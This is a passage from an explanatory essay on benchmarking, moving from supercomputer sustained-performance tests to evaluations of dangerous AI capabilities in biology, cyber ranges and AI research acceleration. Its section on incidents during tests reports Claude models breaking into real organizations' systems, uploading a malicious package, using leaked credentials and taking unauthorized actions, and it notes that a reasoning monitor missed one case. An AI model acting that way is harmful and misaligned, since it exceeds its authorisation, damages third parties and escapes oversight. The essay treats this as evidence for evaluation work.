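The score also has to account for delivery dates, because a supplier who delivers later can usually offer newer chips. NERSC adds up each machine's SSP over the same three years. Suppose supplier X charges $50 million and delivers 10 teraflop/s on the first day, while supplier Y charges $45 million and delivers 13 teraflop/s nine months later. X provides 360 teraflop/s-months and Y provides 351, but Y provides more per million dollars, 7.8 teraflop/s-months against 7.2. Kramer and colleagues argue that judgment informed by measurements works better than rigid scoring. NERSC does not choose by the formula alone, but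 compares the strengths and weaknesses of the bids without giving them points.

### From a promised speed to an accepted machine

Suppliers often bid with machines that don't exist yet. They run the programs on current hardware and project the results, which gives them an opportunity to exaggerate. To address this, NERSC's contract requires the supplier to promise a total amount of sustained performance over the machine's life. A supplier that delivers late can make up the difference with more or faster processors, at its own expense. Competition pushes suppliers to promise a lot, but the contract gives them a reason not to promise more than they can deliver.

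The centre then tests the machine before accepting it and paying in full. NERSC told bidders that the benchmarks would be an integral part of the acceptance test for its eighth system and for Trinity, a machine for the nuclear weapons laboratories. *Performance on Trinity Phase 2* describes three levels of testing for part of Trinity: a production program from each of three weapons laboratories, NERSC's SSP suite, and small tests of single components.

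NERSC keeps running the programs after acceptance. One of its machines got 5% slower every month until the staff restarted it. They noticed the slowdown only because they ran the tests regularly. They never found the cause, but monthly restarts solved the problem. Another time, half the nodes in a machine were 10% slower than the rest, and it took nine months to find out why.

The goal for NERSC-5, set in 2005, was 7.5 to 10 teraflop/s on the centre's programs, averaged over three years. NERSC chose a Cray XT-4 and named it Franklin. While Franklin was still being tested, Kramer (2007), in *PERCU Results in a Reawakened Relationship for NERSC and Cray*, projected that it would reach at least 16.1 teraflop/s, compared with 0.9 for an older IBM machine. Kramer also reports that NERSC had an option to replace Franklin's dual-core processors with quad-core ones. This would have quadrupled each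 node's peak speed but was unlikely to make the programs more than twice as fast, so a buyer who relied on peak speed would have overestimated the benefit.

### Blue Waters and the exascale machines

NCSA in Illinois kept Blue Waters off the TOP500 list and judged it by a version of SSP called Sustained Petascale Performance. *Analyses and Modeling of Applications Used to Demonstrate Sustained Petascale Performance*, by Bauer, Hoefler and colleagues, calls this version a key measure for accepting the machine. NCSA timed programs from start to finish, including reading the input, writing results and saving checkpoints, the files that let a program restart after a failure.

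Including storage in a benchmark can make a large difference. Blue Waters had 1.5 petabytes of memory and could write more than 1 terabyte per second to disk. Suppose a program saves a third of the memory after every two hours of calculation. At 1 terabyte per second, saving takes 500 seconds, or 6% of the total time. If the disks were ten times slower, it would take 5,000 seconds, or 41%, but the machine's LINPACK score would be about the same.

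The goal was to sustain more than 1 petaflop/s on a broad range of programs. NCSA (2013) reports a result of 1.31 petaflop/s from 12 tests, about a tenth of the machine's peak speed of more than 13 petaflop/s. Six programs also ran on the entire machine at over 1 petaflop/s during acceptance.

For a machine with two kinds of processor, Kramer's formula calculates each kind's contribution and adds the two. If real programs average 50 gigaflop/s on each of 20,000 ordinary nodes and 100 on each of 3,000 GPU nodes, the total is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 petaflop/s. Accelerators therefore count only for the speed that real programs get from them.

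NCSA also paid for 20 science teams to adapt their programs to Blue Waters. Unlike most tuning for LINPACK, this work could keep helping the users after the tests.

The Energy Department took a similar approach to its exascale machines. Its Exascale Computing Project gave each of 11 major applications a figure of merit, which measures useful work per second in units that suit the science. At least half of the applications had to reach 50 times the figure they had achieved on the department's earlier machines. For WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, the figure is

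(0.1 × grid cells + 0.9 × particles) / seconds per time step

*Pushing the Frontier in the Design of Laser-Based Electron Accelerators* (Fedeli, Huebl and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulation performance rose about 500-fold between an older program on NERSC's Cori and WarpX on Frontier. Frontier's peak speed was only about 60 times Cori's, so much of the improvement came from better software. Measuring the combined gain suits a department that wants more science, but a buyer comparing hardware would have to run the same program on both machines.

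### Expense, comparison and ageing

The programs in these tests are hard to move to a new machine and harder to tune, and suppliers have trouble assembling enough hardware to run them at full size. Kramer puts the practical limit at five to eight full applications. A supplier may also tune its machine for those few. This is less harmful than tuning for LINPACK, because scientists use these programs in their work, but it may not help the hundreds of projects that run other programs.

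The results are also hard to compare across centres. *How to measure useful, sustained performance* (Kramer, 2011) points out that communities differ on what counts as useful work. A score of 1.31 petaflop/s on NCSA's programs can't be compared with a score on NERSC's, so nobody can use such scores for a world ranking. JLESC's *Simplified Sustained System performance benchmark* proposes estimating application performance from simple existing tests. That would take less effort, but it would bring back the problem of finding a simple test that predicts performance on the real work.

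Outsiders could not easily check the early results. Berkeley Lab first made all the programs and test cases openly available to suppliers and researchers with the request for bids for NERSC's sixth system.

Workloads also change over time, and tests built from them become outdated. NERSC was already using its fifth version of SSP in 2005, and the first had averaged the NAS Parallel Benchmarks. About five years after Blue Waters arrived, Bauer, Anisimov and colleagues were updating its test suite. New hardware can also disrupt the method. *A Metric for Evaluating Supercomputer Performance in the Era of Extreme Heterogeneity* reports that NERSC evaluated Cori's two types of node separately, without a combined score. A centre that updates its tests to keep them relevant has to give up the long, unbroken record that LINPACK provides.

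### Starting from a path to harm

Someone evaluating an AI for dangerous capabilities has no workload to sample, but can write down how the harm could happen. This means stating who would act, which steps they can't manage now, and what help would get them past those steps. A trained virologist would need different help than someone with no laboratory experience, so a model could be useless to one and valuable to the other.

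Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of obtaining materials, a 5% chance of making the laboratory work succeed and a 60% chance of avoiding discovery. The chance of completing all three steps is 2.4%. A model that guarantees the materials raises the overall chance to only 3%, while one that increases the chance of laboratory success to 25% raises the overall chance to 12%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on the laboratory step.

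If the number of attempts stays the same, the expected extra harm is

A × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where A is the number of attempts, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and D is the damage from a success. An uplift trial estimates p₁ − p₀ for a part of the path. The other two numbers have to come from elsewhere, such as police records and studies of past attacks. A model might also increase A by persuading more people that they could succeed.

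### An uplift trial in biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together imitate producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

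Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. None of the differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In a statistical model combining the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

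The result is much less dramatic than models' scores on written questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. A developer who looked only at this test could overestimate how much o3 would help a beginner, because the test supplies a well-described problem. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice that something has gone wrong, may not know how to describe it, and has to carry out the advice by hand.

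The trial does not rule out a large effect on completing the workflow, because so few people completed it. Based on the standard error for a difference between two success rates, the AI group's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points below the rate without AI to 6 points above it. The upper end would be nearly double the rate without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

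The trial also tested only novices, using models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Experiments with people take weeks of laboratory time, plus time for analysis, so when this one appeared in February 2026, its result was already out of date as an upper limit on what AI could contribute. It still helps to judge how far to discount a score on written questions, although that discount may shrink as models get better at spotting a user's mistakes.

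### A simulated company network

Hacking needs no laboratory, so evaluators can copy much more of the real task. A cyber range is a network of computers built for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the UK's AI Security Institute used to test models. One imitates a company's network, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking data from a protected system. A competition puzzle usually tests one weakness, but here the model has to keep track of what it has found and use it many steps later.

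With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best single attempt completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so by time the model was only 43% of the way through. Counting steps therefore made it look closer to finishing than it was.

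A model soon completed the remaining steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had carried out the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high rate.

The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A success therefore shows that a model can take over a poorly defended network of this kind, but not how well it would do against a company that notices and responds. Evaluators could add defenders, but the score would then depend on the skill level they chose for them.

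### Research acceleration at Anthropic

If models speed up an AI company's own research into better models, their abilities could grow faster than the company or a government can respond. Anthropic has a capability threshold for this risk, which Cotra (2026) summarises as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

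No test of a single model can measure how much AI speeds up a company's work. A model could do well on research tasks and barely speed up the company if its staff spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Surveying the staff doesn't reliably measure the effect either. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in estimating such effects.

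METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used records from inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators worked there for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

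METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

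The unreleased models affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

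METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Under the central estimates of an 80% share and a 90% increase in pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old rate. Whether that meets Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads "plausibly" and how much faster one expects progress to get. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it might do so imminently, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

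A doubling of progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra's argument starts from the fact that models improve through both more computation and better methods. If better methods supplied half of the old progress and computation grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. Under the simple assumption that each contributes equally,

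speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computation)

so tripling the speed with the same computation takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12. Two weak estimates that agree are somewhat better than one, but the calculation depends heavily on the equal split between labour and computation.

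The assessment has some of the same weaknesses as a benchmark. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated and use tasks with clear answers, so METR is unsure how far the results extend to other work. Readers also can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Even so, METR could question the company's own conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

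### Incidents during tests

In 2026 several models did real damage while developers were testing them, which gave evaluators evidence they could not have set out to collect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much fuller analysis.

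All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

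As evidence of ability, these cases have an advantage over tests on a simulated network, because the models broke into systems that real organizations had set up. They don't show how often the models would succeed, since nobody chose the targets to be representative. The models also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products and had been instructed to carry out an attack.

The cases revealed more about behaviour. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw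 the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in favour of continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did similar things in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise. Anthropic is therefore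 cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

Finding incidents also takes effort. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs but left out a set that contained the fourth case. It noticed the omission while collecting records for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious, after an automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for a model to review. Some failures are hard to spot even in the right record. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the reasoning that the systems were simulated.

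Such incidents can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions. Connecting a test to real systems to make it more realistic can therefore cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

### The harm that nobody can stage

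A computing centre can check its prediction before it pays for a machine, as NCSA did with Blue Waters, but an evaluator who estimates that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success will probably never be able to check that estimate.

Waiting to see whether an attack succeeds is also a poor substitute for testing for the danger. Suppose that five groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 2% chance of success. The probability of ten years without a successful attack is 0.98^50, or 36%. If a model doubles each group's chance to 4%, the probability is still 13%. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model had made the attempts more likely to succeed.

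The problem is more severe for some kinds of harm than for others. A bank can hire testers to attack its live network while its staff defend it, and an AI model could take part under close supervision. Research acceleration happens inside the AI company, where evaluators can measure it directly, though only after it has begun. For biological weapons, evaluators have to test separate steps with harmless materials, then judge how likely someone would be to complete the whole path. A mistake in that judgment could outweigh the precision gained by testing the steps.

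Evaluators may also choose the wrong path. NERSC can look up which programs its users ran, but nobody has a list of future attacks. Anthropic's tests missed a combination of conditions that occurred by accident, and a determined attacker would look for one. Outside experts could help find missing paths if evaluators published the ones they test, just as NERSC gained from publishing its programs and data. But a detailed path to a biological weapon is too dangerous to publish, so only a few people can check whether evaluators are testing the right steps.
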